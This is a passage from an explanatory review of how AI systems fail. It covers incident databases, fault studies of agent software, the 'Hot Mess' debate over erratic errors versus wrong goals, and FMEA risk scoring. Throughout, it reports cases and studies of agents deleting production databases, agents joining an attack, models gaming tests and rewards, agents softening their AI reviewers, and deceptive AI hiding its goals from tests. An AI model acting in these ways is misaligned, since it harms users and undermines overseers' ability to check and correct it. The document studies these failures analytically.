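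STPA is much easier after an accident, when everyone knows which token mattered. Beforehand, somebody at PocketOS would have had to think of a forgotten file as part of the system. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models effective at working through the checklist, which could help analysts think of more possibilities. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI tools and finds new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report sent out with unresolved errors. An engineer still has to look for hazards that are missing from the tool's list, and automation bias makes those easy to overlook.

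## Which failures appear most often in incident records?

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, because a hazard that one engineer overlooks may already have caused an accident at another company. Counting these reports is the simplest way to rank failures, but the rankings differ between collections. In public databases, which rely mostly on news reports, fraud and other deliberate misuse make up a large share of incidents. In software developers' own records, the most common faults are ordinary ones, such as a program receiving data in an unexpected format.

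### Six ways AI causes harm

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Hoffmann studied more than 200 of its records, traced how each system's behaviour led to harm, and identified six recurring mechanisms. These records were not chosen at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against 200 randomly sampled records.

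Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, developers build a system to do harm, such as an app that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In misuse, someone does harm with a system meant for other purposes. For example, members of the forum 4chan used a voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. The third is an attack on the AI system itself. Most attacks in the database are experiments that harmed nobody, but users also attack chatbots to get past their safeguards.

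The other three mechanisms are unintentional. AI failure covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. For example, an algorithm in Arkansas mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of home care for more than 19% of people in a Medicaid programme. A failure of human oversight occurs when the people who should catch such errors let them through, as the ETS reviewers did.

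Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but causes harm where it is used. Starbucks used software to match staffing to expected demand, so workers' hours kept changing at short notice. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system sent police out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911.

AI failure was the most common mechanism and contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Hoffmann takes this as a sign that organisations still use AI for jobs it cannot do reliably. But the category is broad enough to include wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, the racial gap in COMPAS scores and crashes of cars with driver assistance, so the total doesn't show whether group bias or distribution shift is more common.

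In another 48 incidents, someone had used AI to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. At least 24% of the sample therefore involved deliberate harm. An incident can involve several mechanisms, so the categories overlap.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, because many incidents involved simple systems built for one purpose. Hoffmann judged this from cases rather than calculating a correlation, and simple systems have had more years to cause incidents. Still, the cases show that regulators would miss many harms if they watched only the models trained with the most computing power.

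### How much of the record is deliberate misuse?

A large part of the public record is deliberate misuse rather than accidents, so a total count of "AI incidents" includes many cases in which the AI did what its user wanted.

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify the records in the AI Incident Database. It labels about half of them intentional. The largest category is "malicious actors", which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. System failures and limitations come second. The most common type of AI system in the records is a deepfake video generator.

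In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that someone caused intentionally has risen every year. The falling share does not by itself show that AI has become more reliable, because a share can also fall when other kinds of incidents grow faster.

When total incidents rise quickly, one cause's share can fall even as the number of incidents it causes grows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 there were fewer than 100 a year. If a lack of capability or robustness had caused 30% of the incidents in 2024 and 25% in 2025, the number of such incidents would still have risen from about 70 to about 91.

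Daniel Atherton, who edits the database's regular summaries, sorts new records by theme. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records added from May to July 2026, and his earlier edition lists 109 from February to April. The table combines the two editions, merging a few groups that differ slightly between them.

| Group | New records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 49 | 19% |
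| Political and geopolitical manipulation | 41 | 16% |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 29 | 11% |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 25 | 10% |
| Misuse of private data, identity or likeness | 24 | 9% |
| Sexual images and sexualised harassment | 23 | 9% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 23 | 9% |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 20 | 8% |
| Decisions by police, government and other institutions | 15 | 6% |
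| Pricing, employment, gambling and profiling | 8 | 3% |

Scams, political manipulation and sexual images are nearly always deliberate, and together they make up 44% of these records. Exceptions include the chatbot Grok wrongly labelling a real video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake. Some of the cybersecurity and identity cases are deliberate too, so the deliberate share is probably close to the half that MIT reports.

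Hoffmann, by contrast, found that most incidents were unintentional. Part of the difference may be that Hoffmann counted an incident as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. Incidents in which developers ignored an obvious danger are hard to classify as either intentional or unintentional.

The deletions at Amazon and PocketOS both appear in the February to April edition, among only seven records about agents that failed at ordinary work. Atherton noticed an increase in such cases, but they remain a small part of the public record.

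### What engineers' records contain

Software developers' own records of what goes wrong look very different. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed fault reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running AI agents. They read a random sample of 385 by hand, with each type of project making up the same share of the sample as of the full collection.

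The breakdown covers 370 faults in four groups. The largest group is infrastructure, with 155 faults (42%). Nearly half of these involved other software that an agent depends on. For example, one agent framework could not be installed on Windows because it needed a library that does not support Windows.

Another 86 faults (23%) were in reasoning and control, but more than half of these were problems with the connection to the language model, such as requests in an outdated format. Context and memory accounted for 67 (18%), including a download that failed because some file names contained Cyrillic letters. The remaining 62 (17%) were in the agents' use of tools and outside services.

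The two most common root causes were data in the wrong form for the next component (28.0%) and changes in outside software (21.9%). Only 6.8% of the faults showed up as strange behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role.

A project's fault reports can miss bad decisions by agents, because they cover what developers can repair in the code, and an agent can delete the wrong database even when its code works perfectly. Most of the sample also came from frameworks for building agents, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, 83.8% said the categories covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted more on errors of meaning and on coordination between agents.

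Many of these faults, such as failed installations, also harmed nobody. The incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) are more likely to involve harm, because each one affected users or set off an alert to the engineers on duty. The paper covers 150 incidents in working systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies.

All of these systems combined several components. In a typical one, a search component retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Failures occurred most often in retrieval (25.3% of incidents), followed by output generation (20.7%), tools (19.3%), coordination of steps (18.7%), and data exchange between components (16.0%).

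At one company, a scheduled job began indexing documents with a new model while the system still used the old one to interpret users' questions. The search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model turned them into fluent answers. Nobody noticed until a user complained nine days later. The company created this distribution shift itself, because its search was now comparing questions and documents that had been processed by different models.

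In 51% of the incidents, the failure was silent, meaning that every automatic check reported a healthy system. People took 4.2 days on average to discover a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true share is probably higher, because failures that nobody discovers are never recorded.

The order of the five categories is less certain. The largest has 38 incidents and the smallest 24, so a different sample could easily change the ranking. Paul and Nandy also included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so failures between components make up a larger share than they would in a sample of all AI systems. The 53 company incidents came from a few organisations.

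The public and engineering records differ mainly because different people write them for different purposes. Few journalists would report that a program failed to install, and a developer has nothing to fix when a criminal uses a voice generator that works as designed. Neither kind of record has a main category for specification gaming, such as an agent editing a test so that its code passes. Such a case could appear under several headings, or under none if nobody notices it, so these counts can't show how common the failure is.

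### Why a count is not a rate

To learn how dangerous a system is to use, we need the number of incidents per use. Incident records give only the number that somebody noticed, reported and added to a collection:

recorded incidents = number of uses × risk per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose people use a type of AI system 100 million times in a year, one use in 50,000 leads to an incident, and a database records 5% of incidents. The database will then contain 100 incidents. The next year it contains 200. The table shows three of the many possible explanations for the increase.

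| | Uses | Risk per use | Actual incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year: safer, but used more | 400 million | 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Second year: better recording | 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more dangerous | 100 million | 1 in 25,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

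Under the first explanation, recorded incidents have doubled but the risk per use has halved. That should reassure someone deciding whether to use the system, but it might not reassure a regulator, because twice as many people have been harmed. Under the second explanation, only the number of recorded incidents has changed.

Public databases don't record how much AI is used, so their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The OECD, which runs its own incident monitor, reports that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison accounts for growing interest in AI, but the number of news stories is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

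Collections also vary widely in the share of incidents they record. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically in several languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database lists for all of 2025.

In a business survey in the AI Index, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's annual total rose by 55%. But among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey results depend on what each organisation noticed and was willing to admit.

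An editor's interests can shape the counts too. Of the 25 political records added from May to July 2026, 14 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed AI-generated media around the country's election, then searched local coverage for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The dates when records were added can also mislead, because many new records describe old events. One concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023.

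Collections also differ in what they count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm. There is also no agreed rule on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the AI Incident Database, one record covers the Waymo cars that drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California, and another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's moderation system wrongly banned. But two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago have separate records.

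Some harms hardly appear in incident records because they don't happen as a single event. Hoffmann's examples include AI's energy use, students who rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. For the same reason, group bias in hiring may enter a database only if somebody sues.

The same limits apply to the 695 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues studied. Compulsory reporting would reduce the dependence on journalists. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for the rest. But even with every such report, an authority couldn't calculate a risk without knowing how often people used each system.

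### How far coders agree

People who agree that an incident belongs in a database may still classify it differently. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports of ten incidents. They rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings, and judged its cause, its type of risk and its risk level under the EU's AI Act.

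The researchers measured agreement on severity with weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Disagreement here is the squared difference between two ratings, so a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The two reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so their disagreement was 69% of that expected by chance. They agreed more on the EU risk level, at 0.56.

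Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate. Kappa can also be low when most ratings are at the same level, as they might be if a typical incident involved only one or two of the ten types of harm. But the reviewers had the same reports and instructions, so a ranking based on one expert's severity ratings could be quite different if another expert rated the incidents.

Language models matched this standard on severity fairly easily, but the standard is low. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models tested agreed with the reviewers' final verdict less than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the final verdicts in every category at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other. However, the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them.

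Clearer criteria can help human coders as well. When two researchers in Shah and colleagues' study first judged which projects counted as agentic AI, their agreement was only 0.32 on a similar scale. After they discussed their differences and refined the criteria, it rose to 0.83 in a second round. Severity may be harder to settle this way, because people can agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about how bad it was.

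The models did best on questions about cause, including whether someone had acted intentionally. All eight comfortably exceeded the human standard on these questions without changes to their instructions. MIT's finding that about half of the recorded incidents are deliberate is therefore more trustworthy than its severity ratings, especially since Atherton's manual grouping gives a similar figure.

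## Will serious failures come from wrong goals or from erratic behaviour?

Records of past incidents are weak evidence of how AI systems will fail once they are much more capable. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody wanted, or it might behave unpredictably and cause harm without working towards anything in particular. A system with a wrong goal could resist attempts to stop it, whereas an erratic one mainly requires good protection against accidents.

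### Consistent and erratic error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve and tasks get harder. They used a standard method from statistics, which splits a system's error on a question into two parts:

total error = consistent error + erratic error

Consistent error, which statisticians call squared bias, is the squared distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Erratic error, which they call variance, is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average.

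Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 50 mg. A model that always answers 60 mg has a squared error of 10² = 100, all of it consistent. A model that answers 40 mg half the time and 60 mg the other half has the same total error, but its average is right, so all of the error is erratic. A third model alternates between 55 mg and 65 mg. Its average is 60 mg, so it has a consistent error of 100, an erratic error of 25 and a total error of 125.

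Hägele and colleagues focus on a ratio that they call "error incoherence":

erratic share = erratic error ÷ total error

The three models have erratic shares of 0, 1 and 0.2. Hägele and colleagues compare a model with a share of 0 to a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal, and one with a share of 1 to a "hot mess" with no stable goal.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers or runs for each question or task. For the science questions, they put ten sets of worked examples in front of each question and sampled three answers with each set.

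Their most robust finding is that the erratic share rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. This held for every model and type of task. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

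Raising the models' reasoning settings improved accuracy and slightly reduced the erratic share of error for most models. Averaging several answers reduced the erratic share much more. If a model has a consistent error of 10 and an erratic error of 90, averaging ten independent answers cuts the erratic error to 9 and leaves the consistent error at 10, so the erratic share falls from 90% to 47%. But averaging works only when someone can collect the answers before acting, so it doesn't help once an agent has done something like delete a database.

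Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest questions, a larger share of their error was erratic, because erratic error fell more slowly than consistent error.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models ended up closer to that point, and consistent error fell much faster with model size than erratic error did. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

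### The forecast of industrial accidents

More capable AI will get longer and harder tasks, and errors on long tasks are mostly erratic. Hägele and colleagues therefore think future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

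They also give a theoretical reason. A language model produces one step after another, and nothing in its design makes those steps lead to a goal, so training has to do that. Small variations also build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions can't be undone.

The forecast does not apply to wrong goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Consistent error can come from a gap between what the model does and what its training rewards, or from a gap between what the training rewards and what the developers wanted. Greater capability should close the first gap, but it does not fix a badly chosen reward, such as one that a billing agent can earn by editing its tests. Hägele and colleagues therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking.

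### When improvement looks like incoherence

The erratic share can rise simply because a system gets better. Take a task that an agent either passes (1) or fails (0), and let p be its success rate. Its average result is p and the right result is 1, so:

consistent error = (1 − p)²

erratic error = p(1 − p)

total error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

erratic share = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

On a single pass/fail task, the erratic share of an agent's error equals its success rate. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, consistent error falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and erratic error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. The erratic share therefore rises from 50% to 90%, even though the agent has become more predictable.

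Over many tasks, the erratic share depends on how the failures are spread across tasks as well as on the success rate. Both agents described earlier succeed 90% of the time, but the one that always fails the same tasks has an erratic share of 0, while the one that fails at random has a share of 0.9.

This arithmetic applies exactly to each test in the software experiment and, less directly, to the multiple-choice questions, where the researchers used other measures of error. It may account for part of the rise among larger models on hard questions. But it can't account for the results on easy questions, where larger models were more accurate and a smaller share of their error was erratic. It also doesn't explain the finding about long reasoning, because models did worse on questions that took them longer, and on a single pass/fail task that would have lowered the erratic share.

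The ratio also doesn't distinguish a slip from a rare but purposeful act. Suppose that, on every task, one agent makes a careless mistake in 1% of its runs and another skilfully sabotages the work in 1% of its runs. Both have an erratic share of 99%. If the sabotage had a particular trigger, such as a sign that nobody was watching, tests that included the trigger would reveal a consistent error, but the testers would have to think of including it.

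### What the critics dispute

The study drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests a muddled system, although the ratio measures only how much of the system's error is erratic. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would make almost entirely erratic errors, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals.

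Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that such a model would be much safer than one with mostly consistent errors. Sohl-Dickstein argued that if the model did pursue a goal it was not trained for, that goal would differ between copies and change over time. This would help if the danger came from many copies working together for months, but it helps less if one bad run can do the damage, as at PocketOS.

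They also disagreed about whether the erratic share of errors rises with model size. RobertM pointed out that it stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it rose only slightly, and only on the hardest of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three settings showed a robust rise. Those two were the experiment with very small models and a survey of people's opinions. The third setting, which tested actual language models, had mixed results.

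Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a survey in which four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single set of goals. The more intelligent an entity seemed, the less coherent people judged it to be. RobertM thinks this kind of coherence has little to do with the ability to do harm, because people are far more dangerous to ants than ants are to people, even though an ant may seem more single-minded than a person.

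The most important disagreement is about deception. RobertM complained that the study assumes away an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to act on different goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an AI fits the framework easily, because reliably causing an outcome people didn't want is a consistent error. That is true once the AI acts, but while it is hiding its goal, it gives the right answers in tests. The measurements then capture only its ordinary mistakes, so the results can't rule out an AI of this kind.

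The team had written the blog post about the study in a hurry, and Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for parts of it and revised it. He kept the industrial-accident forecast but called the results "a piece of evidence" for it instead of "evidence". He also narrowed a claim that scale does not imply "supercoherence" to one about errors, and acknowledged that the method needs well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error incoherence" where the first abstract had "incoherence".

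The researchers compared attempts at the same question, but difficulty may also explain more of the result than they allow. Suppose a short chain of plausible reasoning can lead only to answer B, while longer chains can lead to B, C or D. The question itself will then make longer attempts give more scattered answers, whatever the model. People who run agents on long tasks should still expect erratic errors, but they can't assume that shorter reasoning would prevent them.

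Erratic errors may also have several causes that need different remedies. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an agent can lose track of an important instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information but weigh it wrongly. The essay proposes rerunning failed cases with the instruction repeated just before the decision, then with a way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the model's values. The essay predicts that most failures come from lost instructions, but it doesn't report running this test. The PocketOS agent, which guessed what its deletion would affect, looks like a case of missing information.

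Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models give more varied answers on complex tasks but rejects the conclusions about how to govern AI. Kinne worries about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers gradually move away from reality while staying consistent with each other and passing the usual tests. The framework counts this as a consistent error, since the answers are all wrong in the same direction, but it has no way to detect the error when the test answers are out of date or nobody knows the right ones. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem as the founder of VeracIQ, which offers a method for detecting such drift.

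### Could ordinary safeguards handle both?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, think familiar methods can deal with both accidents and wrong goals. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades and with people still in control.

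Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they want to stop AI from acquiring great power, whereas others try to make sure that a very powerful AI has the right goals. They list many ways to limit AI's power, including audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, narrow access rights and reversible actions. They are sceptical of relying on a person to approve every decision, because this person either slows everything down or approves decisions without properly checking them.

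Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive AI could defeat this process by behaving well only until it had enough power. They see such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it.

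They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. More observation would do much less to tell us the chance of a nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise some exceptions. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, for example, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

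The events of 2026 support parts of their argument and weaken others. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before the main model's release. But if AI has to be tested before it is deployed, the tests must be safe, and this one harmed another company. At PocketOS and Amazon, people could have set narrower access rights or required a second person's approval, but did not.

### Why some researchers expect wrong goals to dominate

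In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one (Fortune, 2026).

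Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that could improve themselves. His view is compatible with the hot mess findings, which come from mid-2025 models. Today's failures could be mostly erratic and harmless, while the most serious future failures could come from wrong goals.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

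Wrong goals may be the more likely source of serious failures because of what customers pay for. AI companies want agents that can finish long, difficult projects, which requires steady work towards a goal over thousands of steps. An agent that keeps losing track will fail at this, so developers have a strong reason to fix it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may finish the project and look successful, so developers are less likely to notice and fix the fault. Such an agent could be dangerous without being perfectly consistent, just as a person can.

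Sohl-Dickstein replies that companies train models to make fewer errors of any kind, without favouring one kind over the other. A model that became perfect at its training task would also pursue exactly the goal it was trained on. But that helps only if training rewards what people want, and evidence on reward hacking shows it often does not.

Some faults in current models already look consistent. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI work on hard-to-check tasks that seems to go well until the user finds that much less has been achieved. It also describes agents instructing their own AI reviewers in ways that sometimes make the reviews less critical. The essay tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems. Such a tendency pushes errors in the same direction each time, but it is far from a plan to take control.

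Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take the 10% figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to treat the number as one well-informed person's judgement, but it doesn't suggest the risk is small, since an estimate of 0.1% would have no track record behind it either.

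### Moderately capable AI and careless people

Most stories about an AI takeover ask whether a brilliant AI could defeat people who respond sensibly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* asks whether a moderately capable one could do catastrophic harm because people respond badly. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

The essay gives several examples of carelessness at leading companies. At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed a model's training reward. Staff had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, an internal agent posted inaccurate advice without approval. An employee followed it and gave other staff temporary access to sensitive data.

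The OpenAI case also shows that a human slip and a wrong goal can be parts of the same failure, because a single slip gave the model a wrong goal that it pursued consistently.

In the essay's future scenarios, a government orders a laboratory to switch off its safety measures, or a company abandons an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs. Some people openly help an AI that has harmful aims because they find it exciting or profitable. The AI might spend years helping them develop a dangerous virus, with some of the work described on public forums, and nobody with the power to stop it does.

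The essay contrasts this with an argument by the researcher John Wentworth, who expects disaster to come from "slop", meaning safety research by early advanced AI that looks convincing but is wrong. People would rely on this research to build stronger systems. This could happen even if everyone were careful, because the mistakes would be too hard to detect.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. An AI that can't improve itself rapidly is much less likely to kill everyone. A disaster short of extinction could also slow AI development by disrupting the chip factories and laboratories it depends on. One reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. The examples were also selected for being striking, and none came close to a catastrophe.

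Both the low-competence view and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* assume that people could often contain a dangerous AI with methods they already know. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure and regulation to make organisations use those methods, as happened with self-driving cars, where they link the failures of Uber and Cruise to poor safety. On the low-competence view, organisations will skip these methods when they are expensive or inconvenient. This disagreement is about how organisations behave, so better measurements of AI models won't settle it.

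### What evidence would favour each view

| Expected source of serious failures | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic behaviour | Agents that repeat the same long task fail in different ways each time | Agents repeat the same harmful act |
| Wrong goals | A model pursues the same unwanted aim in many settings, and hides it when watched | Correcting the reward removes the behaviour everywhere, including where the model expects no checks |
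| Gaps that ordinary safeguards can close | Organisations with good safeguards have few serious incidents, even as agents become more capable | Agents repeatedly get past well-designed safeguards |
| Human incompetence | Investigators mostly find ignored warnings and unused safeguards | The worst incidents happen to careful organisations |

Investigators could test the first two explanations after an accident by restoring the system to its earlier state and running the agent again. If the agent deletes the live database in 95 of 100 reruns, its error is almost entirely consistent. If it does so in only three, the deletion was probably a slip, although a rare deliberate act would produce the same count. The reruns would need an exact copy of the agent's instructions, tools and data, which companies often don't keep.

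The agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident looks more consistent than erratic, since most of the agents on the message board joined the attack. But they influenced each other, so they don't count as hundreds of independent runs. The three deletions by coding agents fit the low-competence view better, because people had given each agent more access than the job required. None of these cases shows what a superintelligent system would do.

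Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that people can check much sooner. They expect AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did better at either, their case that people can keep control would be weaker, especially if AI became very persuasive. People who share Hubinger's concern could still object to waiting for the evidence, because an AI capable enough to settle the question might also be capable enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

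## How can such different risks be compared?

A hospital that wants to use AI this year has to decide which of its system's failures to work on first, without waiting for researchers to agree on how future, more capable systems will fail. The hospital's risks may have little in common. One failure might make some patients wait longer than others, while another might cause no trouble for years and then kill several people in a week.

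Take an imaginary triage assistant in an emergency department that sees 100,000 patients a year. The assistant reads each patient's symptoms and measurements and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them, and a nurse reviews the suggestion. It fails in four ways:

- Group bias: it rates patients who need an interpreter as less urgent than equally ill patients who don't.
- Distribution shift: it underrates illnesses that were rare or absent in its training data, such as a new infection.
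- Specification gaming: its developers rewarded it for the share of patients seen within the target time for their priority. Routine patients have a longer target, so it learned to mark borderline cases as routine.
- Record mix-ups: a member of staff opens the wrong patient's record, and the software doesn't warn them that the measurements don't fit.

All the numbers for this hospital are invented.

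### Scoring each failure

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in the US military in the 1940s and later spread to spacecraft, cars and hospitals. A team goes through a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and gives each failure mode three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effects would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detectability is how hard it is to notice in time, so a failure that staff easily catch gets a low score. The team then multiplies the scores:

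risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | 6 | 7 | 6 | 252 |
| Distribution shift | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Group bias | 3 | 9 | 9 | 243 |
| Record mix-ups | 6 | 8 | 2 | 96 |

However, these scores are only ranks. A severity of 6 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning, as *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains. A one-point change can also affect some products much more than others. If the team raised the severity of group bias from 3 to 4, its product would rise to 324, moving it from third place to first. The same one-point rise for distribution shift would give only 280.

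Very different failures can also get the same score. For example, a fairly common failure that does moderate harm can tie with a rare one that could kill many people. Multiplying ratings on three 10-point scales gives only 120 different products from 1,000 possible combinations.

Shebl and colleagues also checked whether FMEA finds the right failures. Two teams at English hospitals had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine were of kinds the teams had not thought of, and seven of those were missed doses, the most common kind reported. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while the people who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. It isn't clear who was right, because staff report only some of what goes wrong.

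The formula remains popular anyway. It was the dominant scoring method in the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*.

In their September 2026 review of reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI, keeping the list of failures but not using risk priority numbers. They describe 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls, on four levels: technical components, an agent's cycle of planning and checking, its conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. For unsafe actions, for example, the causes include excess permissions, a warning sign is an attempt to run a destructive command, and the controls include a way to undo it. They measure risk as probability times average severity, which has a clear meaning as long as both are real quantities and not ranks.

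*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) keeps a three-part score but replaces detectability with exposure. Its method also sends the most severe failures to a person, which gives some protection against a misleading score.

Khlaaf's more basic objection is that engineers designed FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and keeps failing in the same way until someone changes it. FMEA also examines components one at a time, so it misses failures that arise only from the whole system.

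The method can even produce a score without any data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to a model that has learned to deceive its human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low and the chance of detection as extremely low, which gives an extreme score. That score may be a good reason to investigate, as the paper suggests, but nobody can sensibly compare it with the score for a record mix-up that happens 15 times a week.

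### Fault trees

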